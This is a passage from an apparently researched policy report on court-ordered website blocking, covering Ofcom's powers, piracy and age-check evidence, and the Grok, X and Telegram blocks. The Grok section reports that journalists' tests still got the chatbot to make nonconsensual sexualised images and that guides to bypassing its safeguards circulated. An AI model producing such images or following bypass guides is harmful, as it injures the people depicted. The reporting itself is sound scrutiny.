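The most precise method is to inspect the start of each connection. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it normally sends the site's name unencrypted first, so that a server hosting many sites can respond with the right one. The provider's equipment can read the name and cut only that connection. The equipment has to examine every customer's traffic, which is expensive and worries privacy groups. The method also fails increasingly often, because newer browsers and servers can encrypt the name.

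It can be hard to tell from outside who blocked a site. In *A Bestiary of Blocking*, Afroz and Javed (2018) studied restrictions that sites themselves impose. They found that more pages became unavailable from three places in the EU after its data protection law took effect, because some sites turned Europeans away rather than comply. So if a researcher in Manchester can't open a nudify site, the cause could be a geoblock by the site, a block by the internet provider or a broken server.

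### Mirror sites

An operator can respond to a block by opening a mirror, a copy of the site under another domain name. This is especially easy for a nudify service because the new name can lead to the same server and model. If a court order lists only the old name, providers have no duty to block the new one.

British piracy orders have covered blocked sites' new addresses from the start. The first, against an index of pirated files called Newzbin2, also applied to other addresses whose main purpose was to give access to it. It was a dynamic order, which meant the film companies could notify internet providers of a new address and the providers had to block it without another hearing.

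A dynamic order needs a test for whether two sites are the same. Operators usually keep the same name and design on a mirror so that old customers recognise it, which also makes it easy for a regulator to identify. An operator who changes both may escape the order but will lose some of those customers.

The drawback is that a regulator can add sites to the block list without a judge reviewing each one. If the regulator adds the wrong site, its owner may learn of the mistake only when visitors stop coming. A court can reduce this risk by letting the regulator add only copies of the original site and by giving owners a quick way to object.

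### What Ofcom has to prove

Section 146 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom ask a court for an access restriction order. The order binds companies that give people access to a service, such as internet providers and app stores. Ofcom must show the same continuing breach as for an order against suppliers.

Ofcom must also show that action against suppliers isn't enough, either because a court has already made a supplier order and people in the UK still suffered significant harm, or because such an order would be unlikely to prevent that harm. Parliament presumably put blocking last because it also cuts British adults off from the site's lawful material. When a payment firm withdraws, the operator loses money but adults can still read that material.

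Ofcom doesn't have to spend months on a supplier order that would obviously fail. If a nudify site took no card payments and changed hosts every few weeks, Ofcom could ask for a block at once, arguing that ordering suppliers to drop the site wouldn't work.

The judge then applies the same tests of harm and proportionality as for a supplier order. An access restriction order requires providers to "impede" access, so a provider can probably comply even if some determined users get through. As far as possible, the block must not stop people from reaching other services, which is a strong argument against blocking a shared IP address when blocking a domain name would be enough. Ofcom can also require providers to tell visitors about the order where possible, so visitors would know that a court, rather than the site, had blocked their access.

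Section 147 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* allows an interim order in urgent cases. Ofcom must show that a breach is likely, and the court must have grounds to think that an application for a full order would succeed. The risk and severity of harm must also make it wrong to wait for proof. A court can make either kind of order without first telling the operator, where that is appropriate.

### The forum that Ofcom could not block

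The first service Ofcom investigated under the Act was an online forum about suicide, not an AI service. Campaigners have linked the forum to more than 130 deaths in the UK. The investigation opened in April 2025, according to MLex's *Unnamed suicide forum found in breach of UK online safety regime* (2026), and the forum geoblocked the UK that year. Ofcom monitored the geoblock and became concerned that it didn't work or that the forum wasn't maintaining it consistently. It issued a provisional decision against the provider on 27 February 2026.

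In its final decision in May, Ofcom (2026) fined the American provider £950,000 for failing to protect British users from illegal content that encourages suicide. It also warned that it was preparing to ask a court to block the forum. The geoblock had a serious gap at that point, because registered users in Britain could still log in without disguising their location.

The forum then closed the gap, and on 20 July Ofcom announced that it could no longer seek a block. Most people in Britain could not reach the forum, and Ofcom couldn't identify any further change that would keep more of them out without affecting users worldwide, whom the Act doesn't cover. There was no continuing breach to justify an order, and the provider's failure to pay its fine by the 12 June deadline didn't justify one either. Ofcom had considered asking for a conditional order, which would take effect automatically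 if the forum lifted its geoblock, but concluded that the Act doesn't allow one.

*UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that campaigners condemned the outcome. They had good reason to distrust the geoblock, since the forum's earlier one had failed. But a court-ordered block by providers would have added less that day than it might seem, because both kinds of block act on people who appear to be in the UK. Both miss people who use a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a computer elsewhere and so makes the user appear to be there.

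The important difference is that the forum can remove its geoblock whenever it likes, whereas only a court could have lifted the order. Ofcom also knew of a very small number of registered members who could still reach the forum from Britain without a VPN, apparently for technical reasons outside the forum's control. A court order would probably have blocked them too, because an internet provider knows where its customers live even when a website gets their location wrong.

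The threat of a block seems to have worked better than the fine. The provider didn't pay, but it fixed its geoblock after Ofcom said it was preparing to go to court. Getting that far took 15 months, even though Ofcom treated the service as a priority.

Ofcom also used measures that didn't need a court order. Major search engines removed links to the forum after the investigation. Ofcom wrote to internet providers confirming that its rules on treating traffic equally don't stop their content filters from blocking suicide material. These filters can protect households that leave them on, but the account holder can usually turn them off.

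A nudify service could avoid a blocking order in the same way, by turning British visitors away. Customers abroad could still use it on photos of British women, but a court-ordered block wouldn't stop them either, because they use foreign internet providers.

### The powers Ofcom has asked for

Griffiths also suggested changes to the law in the October 2026 letter that reported how few fines Ofcom had collected. The most important change would let Ofcom seek an order before a breach recurs, when a service has geoblocked the UK or closed but could easily return. This would have solved the problem with the forum. It would also mean restricting a site for something it isn't currently doing, so a judge would need evidence that the site was likely to return, such as an earlier geoblock that failed.

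Another change would allow orders for unpaid fines alone. Griffiths argues that the risk of losing British income, or access to Britain altogether, would deter companies from ignoring fines. The threat should work on a pornography site that has introduced age checks and still earns money from British visitors. It would have little effect on a site that has already left Britain and has nothing there to lose. Blocking a site that now checks ages would also send some of its visitors to sites that don't.

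Griffiths wants a lower threshold for interim orders too. Showing that a breach is likely takes almost as much evidence as getting a full order, so interim orders are of little use in an emergency. Ofcom would prefer a test that requires only grounds to suspect a breach, urgency, and a risk of serious harm to the public interest. An innocent site would be more likely to be blocked temporarily under this test, so the length of the order and the speed of any appeal would matter a great deal.

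The letter also asks Parliament to state clearly that Ofcom can obtain dynamic orders, which cover new sites with the same content or branding. Because any court process takes time, it suggests a new power for Ofcom itself to order a service to act in an urgent case. That might help with a large company, but a hidden nudify operator could easily ignore the order.

The government does not appear to have published a reply by early December 2026. Ofcom said in July that it was working with ministers on whether to strengthen these powers. In a ministerial answer given before the letter and reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Internet*, the government called business disruption measures "sanctions of last resort" and said it fully supported Ofcom in using all its powers. Allowing orders for unpaid fines would make blocking a more ordinary sanction than the government described.

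### What blocking did to piracy

British piracy blocks provide some of the most detailed evidence of how people respond when their internet provider blocks a site. Danaher and colleagues studied three rounds of blocking, in which courts ordered six providers with about 98% of the market to block piracy sites. The first round covered only The Pirate Bay, then the most popular piracy site in Britain. Later rounds covered 19 and 53 sites at once.

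| Sites blocked | Visits to the blocked sites | Visits to other piracy sites | Visits to VPN sites | Visits to paid legal streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, May 2012 | Down 80–95% | Up | Up | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, November 2013 | Down 80–90% | Down for file-hosting sites, but not for torrent sites | Up | Up 8% |
| 53 sites, November 2014 | Down 88% | Down | No clear change | Up 7–12% |

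Almost everyone in Britain faced the same blocks, so the researchers had no unaffected comparison group. They compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all. If the blocks changed behaviour, the heavy users should have changed most. For the 2014 round, the researchers had browsing records from 24,620 people over seven months. For the earlier rounds, the company that tracked the browsing would release only averages for ten groups of users, so those results are less certain.

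Heavy users changed most. In 2014, use of paid streaming rose by a further 1% to 1.7% for each extra monthly visit someone had made to the 53 sites before the block. Heavy users also visited the remaining piracy sites less, but that decline had begun slightly before the block, so Danaher and colleagues make no claim about its exact size.

#### Why many blocks worked better than one

Someone whose usual piracy site is blocked probably knows another. If most of the sites they know are blocked at once, they have to find a new one, learn how it works and risk malware, so paying for a legal service may be easier.

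Fear of punishment seems unlikely to explain the result, although blocking dozens of sites suggests that the authorities are serious. In 2013 visits fell at unblocked file-hosting sites but not at unblocked torrent sites, where users copy files from one another's computers, and fear should have reduced visits to both. The researchers think the blocks removed sites that collected links to the file hosts, which made the files harder to find.

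Research on other countries fits this explanation. Danaher and colleagues cite a Dutch study that found no lasting fall in piracy after providers blocked only The Pirate Bay. When German authorities closed Kino.to, a popular site that linked to pirated films, similar sites replaced it. The closure of Megaupload, by contrast, removed a huge store of files that other sites linked to, and digital film revenue rose by 6.5% to 8.5%.

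#### How much piracy stopped

An 88% drop in visits to the blocked sites doesn't mean that piracy fell by 88%. In an earlier analysis of the 2014 block, total piracy fell by 22% among the people it affected and 16% among all users, according to Smith, in *Website Blocking Revisited*. The 22% is smaller mainly because these people had been using many other piracy sites as well. On the averages in the later paper, those who visited the 53 sites at least once a month made only about 26% of their piracy visits there. If 88% of those visits had stopped and none had moved elsewhere, total piracy would have fallen by about 23%:

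0.26 × 0.88 ≈ 0.23

The measured fall was almost that large, so these users seem to have done little to replace the sites they lost, at least for a few months.

The 2012 figures are harder to interpret. In the group that used The Pirate Bay most, monthly visits to it fell by about 220 per person, while visits to other torrent sites rose by only 22. But a person can download one film or 20 per visit, so fewer visits don't necessarily mean less piracy, and Danaher and colleagues conclude that users carried on through other sites and VPNs. A nudify customer can also make many images per visit, so a regulator that counts only visits could overestimate a block's effect.

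Danaher and colleagues followed users for only three months after each round of blocking, and users may have found new sites later. The film industry's trade association gave unrestricted funding to their research centre, though they say it had no control over the work. The association's members wanted evidence that blocking works, but the researchers also reported that the first block failed.

People who pirated films could switch to Netflix, but a customer who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no comparable lawful service. Some of these customers will give up, and others may search harder than a film fan would. Search engines make replacement sites easy to find, so blocking many sites should work better if search engines also remove those sites and their mirrors from results.

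### Pornography sites, age checks and VPNs

Britain's age checks show what people do when familiar pornography sites become harder to use. An age check is weaker than a block, because an adult who agrees to it can still get in. But in both cases, users may give up, switch to other sites or pretend to be abroad.

Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) estimates that daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after age checks began in July 2025. Visits to sites that introduced checks dropped sharply. Ofcom also looked at 17 sites that never did. Their traffic stayed broadly stable on average, so they don't seem to have absorbed most of the loss, but 10 of them gained visitors, and one grew from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000.

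The real fall in use was probably smaller than a third, because the traffic estimates miss people who turned on a VPN before browsing. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, 47% of adults said they had reduced the amount of pornography they watched. That suggests some use stopped, although people may misreport their habits. Two American studies from 2026 that Ofcom cites found that users moved from sites with checks to sites without them.

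Ofcom's records of children's browsing show the search for alternatives more directly. In one month, 8% of the children aged 8 to 14 visited a pornography site, and half of those visited only sites with age checks. About 87% of all the visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children met an obstacle and left. But one 14-year-old boy who had used only Pornhub before the checks later visited 25 different sites, so a single determined user can create a lot of displacement even when most people give up.

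VPN use in Britain rose quickly after age checks began, then partly fell back. About 650,000 people a day used VPN apps before the checks, more than 1.4 million at the peak and about 900,000 in November 2025, according to Ofcom figures in The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks*. About a third of the extra users therefore remained after four months. The data come from the analytics firm Apptopia, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act*. People also use VPNs for work and privacy, so the figures don't show how many of the extra users were avoiding age checks.

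The British government's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* also describes the doubling as temporary. Only 5% of children in an Ofcom study said they had used a VPN in the past six months to reach content or features meant for people older than them. Others may have used one without admitting it, but the figure suggests that a block could stop many teenagers from making fake nudes on impulse, unless they find another site.

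### What happens to 100 attempted visits

Suppose people in Britain try to visit a newly blocked nudify site 100 times. In the 2014 piracy case, about 12% of visits to the blocked sites continued, partly because of VPNs and partly because a few small providers weren't covered. If the same share applies here, 12 visits still reach the site. Suppose also that half of the other 88 go to a competitor that nobody has blocked:

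12 + (0.50 × 88) = 56

The block then stops 44 of the 100 visits, even though traffic to the blocked site has dropped by 88%. Neither percentage has been measured for nudify sites, so both are assumptions. The table shows how many of the 100 visits remain if the true percentages are different.

| Share of turned-away visits that move to another site | 5% get through the block | 12% get through | 20% get through |
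|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29 | 34 | 40 |
| 50% | 53 | 56 | 60 |
| 75% | 76 | 78 | 80 |

The result depends most on how many blocked users switch to a competitor. If 12% of visits get through the block by VPN, raising the share of the rest that switch from 25% to 75% adds 44 visits for every 100 made before the block. If half switch, raising the share that get through from 5% to 20% adds only about seven. VPNs have less effect because many of the people who use one to reach the blocked site would otherwise have gone to a competitor.

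A regulator should therefore worry more about unblocked competitors than about perfecting one block. Blocking the ten biggest nudify sites would probably stop more visits than blocking the biggest one with better technology. But it would require ten sets of evidence under current British rules, because Ofcom has to prove a breach by each service.

The calculation treats every visit as equally harmful, which is unlikely to be true. After the Pirate Bay block, the clearest rise in visits to VPN sites came from the heaviest users. If nudify customers behave similarly, the 12 visits that get through could produce more than 12% of the images.

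### The American portal for blocked content

The US State Department has been developing a website, freedom.gov, to help people in Europe and elsewhere see content that their governments ban, including alleged hate speech and terrorist propaganda. Reuters reported the plan in February 2026, citing three sources, and Deccan Chronicle carried the report as *US Plans Online Portal To Bypass Content Bans in Europe and Elsewhere*. One source said officials had discussed including a VPN that would make users appear to be in the United States. Officials had expected to unveil the site at that month's Munich Security Conference but delayed it.

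The plan became widely known before the tool did. Pietsch (2026), in *US Plans Site to Help Users Avoid Content Bans Abroad*, relayed the Reuters report for Bloomberg on 18 February, and Heise's *Freedom.gov* reported that an announcement page already made the purpose clear. The business site TechRound later wrote that the portal had launched in January and was routing Europeans' traffic through American servers. But it also quoted the words "get ready" from the page, which suggests the tool wasn't yet working.

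Sarah Rogers, the State Department official in charge, said the site had been "inundated" with British users, who made up a clear majority of its traffic. Visits to an announcement page show curiosity or political support, but not that anyone got round a British restriction.

The likely effect of a State Department portal or VPN on nudify blocks depends on its design. A portal that displayed only selected political material wouldn't help people reach blocked nudify sites. A general VPN would let them reach those sites as easily as a banned news article, unless the State Department filtered it. Since hundreds of thousands of people in Britain already use VPN apps, another free one would probably restore fewer visits than one popular competing nudify site that Ofcom hadn't blocked.

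## Blocking a large platform to make it comply

Governments that block a large platform such as X or Telegram usually want to restore access once it changes its practices, whereas they block nudify sites to stop people using them. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored it within about three weeks, after X promised better safeguards. Brazil blocked X for 39 days in 2024, until it obeyed the country's Supreme Court. Russia blocked Telegram for two years but never got the encryption keys it had demanded.

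### Who gives way first

Blocking a large platform hurts both the platform and the government, and each hopes the other will give in first. The platform loses users and advertising income for as long as the block lasts. The government has to answer to people who used the platform lawfully, and sometimes to the platform's home government.

Suppose a block costs a platform $1 million a week and complying would cost it $5 million. If its managers expect the government to back down within four weeks, they save money by waiting. If they expect the block to last ten weeks, they save money by complying now. On this simple view, a platform should comply when:

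weekly loss × expected remaining weeks > cost of complying

Real owners may resist even a cheap demand, because other governments might copy it or because they have promised in public never to give in. Still, the formula suggests four conditions for success, and each leads to a prediction that could turn out to be wrong:

- **A large market.** Platforms should give in sooner to countries where they have more users and income.
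- **A demand that the platform can meet.** They should accept specific changes more readily than demands that would damage the product everywhere.
- **Credible persistence.** A block that leaks badly, or that the government seems likely to abandon, should achieve little.
- **Rivals ready to take the users.** Platforms should give in sooner if their users are settling in elsewhere, since some will never return.

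If the platform gives in and changes its product everywhere, it also protects local people from users abroad, which a national block can't do.

### The blocks of Grok in January 2026

Indonesia became the first country to block Grok on 10 January. Its communications ministry acted under a 2020 regulation on private online services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026). Article 9 of the regulation requires providers to ensure that their systems don't contain or spread prohibited material. The ministry also told X to explain the harm Grok was causing.

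Malaysia followed a day later. Its regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), had sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding technical safeguards against images that might break Malaysian law, including section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act, which covers obscene content. X replied on 7 and 9 January, mainly about how users could report abuse, according to Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026). The MCMC objected that the replies ignored risks in the tool's design. The objection was reasonable, because users can report a fake nude only after Grok has made it.

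The MCMC told internet providers to restrict Grok's website and mobile app, according to Newswav's *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups*. The communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, said the restriction did not cover the rest of X and would last as long as X's conduct made it necessary, Bernama reported.

This spared people who used X for other things. But a provider that can block Grok's own website can't easily block Grok inside X, because the feature and the rest of the network reach users through the same encrypted connections. Unless X switched the feature off for Malaysians, they could presumably still use it there, where the fake images had spread most publicly.

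The Philippines announced its own ban on 15 January. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, points out that the authorities presented these restrictions as conditional and would restore access once X and xAI showed that they were obeying local law and had added stronger safeguards.

#### What X promised

Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, after 12 days. Officials had met X's representatives two days earlier, and X confirmed that it had put the required safeguards in place. The MCMC relied on X's explanations and "initial confirmation", subject to further monitoring, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The MCMC's announcement did not mention any independent test.

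Indonesia kept its block in place longer. Grok was still blocked when The Star's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026) appeared on 27 January, and Indonesia announced its conditional return on 1 February, 22 days after the block began. By then X had written to the minister, Meutya Hafid, promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter internal policies and a procedure for responding to incidents. In ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*, the ministry's Alexander Sabar called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" and threatened to block Grok again if X broke its promises.

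The extra ten days got Indonesia a written plan, which an official can later compare with what X did. It is unclear whether Indonesia gained anything else, because there is no public evidence that Grok became safer for Indonesians than for Malaysians.

#### Whether X kept its promises

X had announced its main changes on 14 January, while both blocks were in force. According to DW, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that this applied to all users. It also geoblocked the creation of similar images in places where they are illegal. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that the editing restriction wasn't working yet.

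Nine Reuters journalists then gave Grok prompts to see when it would make sexualised images of people without their consent. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (3 February 2026) reports that it still did so at times, even after the journalists warned it that the people pictured did not consent. But Grok's public account on X was no longer producing such images in such large numbers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. X had apparently done more to limit public images than those users made in private.

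The later evidence is mixed too. In April, the Grok app refused the Tech Transparency Project's requests to undress women. In June, Wired found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some of these images may have predated the new safeguards, but guides to bypassing the safeguards were circulating publicly.

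X therefore seems to have partly kept its promises. None of these tests appears to have been run on Grok from Indonesia or Malaysia, and neither government appears to have published results from its own monitoring. Indonesia said it would reimpose the block if it found violations, but without published results, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it should have done so.

### How much the blocks changed Grok

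Several governments were putting pressure on X and xAI that month:

| Date in January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 and 8 January | Malaysia sends notices to X and xAI |
| 8 January | xAI limits image generation and editing to paying subscribers |
| 9 January | xAI replies to Ofcom; three US senators write to Apple and Google |
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens its investigation of X |
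| 14 January | California opens an investigation; X announces restrictions for all users |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens its investigation |

The blocks can't have caused the change of 8 January, because it came two days before Indonesia acted, according to Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026). Malaysia's first notice might have contributed, but so might Ofcom, which had already contacted the companies. Ofcom received xAI's reply on 9 January.

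The restrictions of 14 January are harder to explain. They came four days after the first block, but only two days after Ofcom opened its case. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, by the law firm CMS, attributes them to mounting pressure from Ofcom, California and other regulators. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had also said she would support Ofcom if it sought to block X. That block would have covered the whole social network in a rich country, whereas Malaysia had restricted only Grok.

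The form of the changes also suggests that Indonesia and Malaysia were not the main cause. X restricted photo editing for everyone, as a company would if it faced trouble in many places at once, although it could have satisfied the two countries by restricting only their users. In June, Clubic reported that SpaceX, which by then owned X and xAI, had estimated in its stock market listing documents that its legal risks over Grok exceeded €460 million. Two or three weeks of lost Grok subscriptions in Indonesia and Malaysia were probably worth far less than that.

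The blocks may still have made X act sooner by showing other governments that restricting Grok was possible. They were probably the main reason for the meeting in Malaysia and the letter to Indonesia's minister, since both governments had demanded assurances before they would restore access. Those assurances were much smaller concessions than a worldwide change to Grok.

### The slower British and European cases

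Ofcom and the European Commission chose to investigate X without blocking it, and neither had reached a decision on Grok by early December 2026.

Ofcom concluded on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Its investigation therefore covers Grok as a feature of X, but not the separate service that xAI ran. The Malaysian block was almost the reverse, covering the separate service but not X. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers audited X and Grok using the regulator's own accounts and devices.

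By October, Ofcom had found that some X users could view pornography without proving they were adults. The fault was not directly related to the Grok reports, and X fixed it as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the duties to protect children from harmful content and concentrated on illegal content, which includes fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material. In *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year. It has not yet issued even a provisional finding, so a final decision in 2026 is very unlikely.

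The European Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

X's own risk reports may make this easier to prove. The Act requires very large platforms to assess their risks every year, and Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three reports mentions Grok. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that Grok was either part of X or a related system, and that X had to assess it in either case, though X could argue that it was a separate product.

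Malaysia and Indonesia obtained promises from X within weeks, while the British and European cases are still open after almost a year. But Ofcom has tested the product and can require documents, and a final decision from either the British or the European regulator would bind X, which a letter to a minister may not.

X has also made concessions to Ofcom and the EU without being blocked. In May 2026 it promised Ofcom faster reviews of illegal hate and terrorist content and quarterly performance data for a year, according to Ofcom (2026). The EU fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over blue checkmarks that could mislead users. In July 2026 the EU accepted X's proposals for correcting the breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

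X is still fighting the fine in the EU's General Court. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's challenge (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Blocking X in Europe would almost certainly provoke a stronger American reaction than the fine has.

### Brazil's block of X

The most complete precedent concerns posts on a social network rather than AI. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court had ordered X to suspend accounts accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy, many belonging to supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Elon Musk, X's owner, called the orders censorship and said in April 2024 that X would resist them even if it lost all its revenue in Brazil.

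On 17 August X closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened its legal representative with arrest. Brazilian law requires a company like X to have a representative in the country who can receive court orders. Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a new representative. When it didn't, on 30 August he ordered internet providers to block the platform, and a panel of five justices unanimously upheld the order three days later.

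Moraes also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX. SpaceX was then separate from X, and its other shareholders had no part in the dispute. On 13 September Moraes took 18.35 million reais in unpaid fines from the accounts of X and Starlink, about 11 million of it from Starlink, and released the rest. The argument that Starlink was a bystander would be weaker today, since SpaceX now owns X.

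More than 20 million Brazilians lost access to a platform they used for news, work and conversation. Anyone who used a VPN to reach it risked a fine of 50,000 reais a day. Bluesky, a similar network, gained more than 2 million users within days, most of them Brazilian.

On 18 September X reappeared for many users after it began sending its traffic through Cloudflare, whose addresses providers could not block without cutting off other sites. X said this was an accident. Cloudflare helped the authorities separate X's traffic, and Moraes imposed new fines. Two days later X's lawyers named a legal representative. X also suspended the accounts and paid the remaining fines, which brought the total to 28.6 million reais, or about $5 million. On 8 October Moraes let X return.

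The block is much more likely to have caused this result than the Asian blocks are to have caused the outcome with Grok. X did exactly what the Brazilian court had demanded, and no other government was asking for the same things. The Starlink freeze complicates the explanation, but Moraes had ended it a week before X named its representative. That left the block and the new fines as the main pressures, and Bluesky's growth gave X a reason to hurry.

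X did not keep complying with every order. In February 2025 Moraes fined it another 8.1 million reais for failing to hand over data about a user. The block also contributed to a diplomatic dispute with the United States, though the prosecution of Bolsonaro was a large part of it. The US government imposed sanctions on Moraes in July 2025, accusing him of suppressing free expression among other things, and lifted them that December.

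### Russia's block of Telegram

Russia's security service, the FSB, demanded keys from Telegram to decrypt the messages of users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram replied that it did not hold the keys to its end-to-end encrypted "secret chats" and could comply only by weakening the encryption for everyone. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that argument and found that the demand violated the right to private life.

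A Moscow court ordered a block on Telegram on 13 April 2018, after a hearing that lasted less than 20 minutes. Telegram moved its traffic to IP addresses belonging to Amazon and Google, and the Russian regulator, Roskomnadzor, blocked those too. At its peak the block covered more than 15 million addresses. Telegram mostly kept working, but the block disrupted online shops, a language school and other unrelated services.

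Telegram had about 30 million Russian users by 2020, according to Durov, and government departments were using it to publish information about COVID-19. On 18 June 2020 Roskomnadzor lifted the block, citing Durov's willingness to fight terrorism and extremism, although Telegram had not handed over the keys.

Russia then improved its equipment. Under a law that took effect in November 2019, internet providers must install devices that let Roskomnadzor inspect and slow traffic centrally. In March 2021 Roskomnadzor used them to slow down Twitter, as X was then called, and demanded that the company delete about 3,000 posts. At first the filter also slowed unrelated sites whose names contained "t.co", Twitter's link-shortening domain, including microsoft.com and reddit.com. Two months later Roskomnadzor eased the restriction and said Twitter had deleted 91% of the posts.

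The same government failed against Telegram but largely succeeded against Twitter three years later. It had better equipment the second time, but its demand was also much easier to meet.

Russia's aims have changed since then. It blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter after invading Ukraine in 2022. In August 2025 it restricted calls on Telegram and WhatsApp while promoting MAX, a state-backed messenger that phone sellers have had to preinstall since September 2025. In February 2026 it began slowing all of Telegram. Russia has less need for Telegram to accept its terms now that a domestic substitute is available, and the restrictions look more like an attempt to replace Telegram.

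### Comparing the four blocks

| Case | Demand | Duration | Concession | Cost to bystanders | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Grok | Prevent sexual deepfakes | 22 days | Written plan for safeguards | Lawful users lost Grok | Partial, judging by tests elsewhere |
| Malaysia and Grok | Safeguards in the tool itself | 12 days | X's confirmation that it had added them | Lawful users lost Grok | Partial, judging by tests elsewhere |
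| Brazil and X | Name a representative, suspend accounts, pay fines | 39 days | All three | Over 20 million people lost X; Starlink lost money | Mostly lasted, with a new fine in 2025 |
| Russia and Telegram | Hand over encryption keys | 26 months | No keys | Unrelated businesses lost service | Conflict resumed in 2025 |

Russia was one of Telegram's most important markets, but blocking Telegram there did not make it comply. Malaysia is a small market, yet it got an answer from X in 12 days. X had already announced most of what Malaysia wanted, so it had little more to do to comply.

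The kind of demand seems to explain the results best. X could name a representative in Brazil and restrict Grok's image tools without giving up its business. Telegram didn't have the encryption keys Russia demanded, and giving Russia access to private messages would have damaged its reputation everywhere.

Keeping up pressure on a platform seems to require both a patient government and a block that works. Russia kept its order in force for more than two years, but most users could ignore it. Brazil's block had a serious gap for about a day before the authorities closed it.

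Competing platforms probably mattered in Brazil. People who lost Grok could turn to other chatbots, but nobody appears to have published how many did. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions, particularly since Brazil met all of them.

If a government demands that Grok stop making fake nudes, xAI can comply, since other companies' chatbots refuse such requests. Blocking a nudify service to make it comply would fail, because the service sells nothing else and so has little to bargain over.

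### Lawful speech and the risk of censorship

Blocking a whole platform silences people who have done nothing wrong. When Brazil blocked X in 2024, a journalist in São Paulo lost access along with the accounts Justice Moraes wanted suspended. Blocking Grok did less of this harm because people could still publish on X, though they lost a tool for lawful writing and research.

The more serious objection is that blocking works just as well for a government that wants to censor. In June 2021 Nigeria blocked Twitter two days after the company deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari. The government lifted the block seven months later, after saying that Twitter had agreed to register locally, appoint a representative and pay tax. Judged only by those concessions, the block succeeded. In 2022 West Africa's regional court ruled that it had violated freedom of expression.

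Governments can also use their powers against deepfakes to block many other kinds of content. Indonesia's ministry blocked more than 2.7 million items of "negative content" in 2025, according to The Star. About three quarters concerned online gambling, which leaves some 650,000 on other subjects. In Malaysia, human rights groups have long complained that the authorities use section 233 against political speech. A platform that complies with an order about fake nudes may find it harder to refuse when the same official objects to a satirist.

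People who defend blocking in extreme cases usually want an independent court to control it. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey, where a court had cut off all of Google Sites to block one page that insulted the memory of the country's founder. A student lost access to his or her own unrelated academic website. The European judges required a strict legal framework and effective review by a court. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok by administrative order, without first asking a judge.

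A judge's approval alone does not meet this condition, however. Moraes investigated the accounts, issued the orders, punished X for disobeying them and decided when it could return. The panel's review gave the block more legitimacy, but Brazil could have answered its critics better if it had divided these jobs among different judges.

Defenders also ask for time limits. Under the Digital Services Act, a national regulator can ask a court to restrict a platform for four weeks at a time, with a limited number of extensions. For X, which has its EU headquarters in Dublin, that would be an Irish court. The breach must be continuing and causing serious harm, and it must amount to a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Sexual images of children would probably meet this test, but fake nudes of adults might not. With a time limit, the government has to justify each extension, but the platform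 also knows how long it may have to wait.

Narrow demands reduce the risk further, so Malaysia's refusal to block all of X was sensible. But it asked for "effective safeguards" without publishing a standard for them, and then accepted X's word that they were in place. A government could publish a test before it blocks anything, such as a set number of attempts to use the tool to undress photos of adult volunteers, and restore access when those attempts fail. Officials would then find it harder to add unrelated demands about political speech, and outsiders could repeat the test after the block ended.

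## Encrypted messages and models that run without a platform

Fines, arrests and blocks work much better against a company that could comply today but chooses not to than against one that would first have to rebuild its product. Telegram appears to have been in both positions. French police asked for user data that it had, and it mostly ignored them until Pavel Durov's arrest, after which it began to supply the data. Russia demanded encryption keys that Telegram said it didn't have, and never got them.

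Neither end-to-end encryption nor open-weight models explain why nudify bots stay up on Telegram. End-to-end encryption prevents a platform from reading its users' messages, and an open-weight model lets someone make fake nudes at home without a platform.

### What Telegram can read

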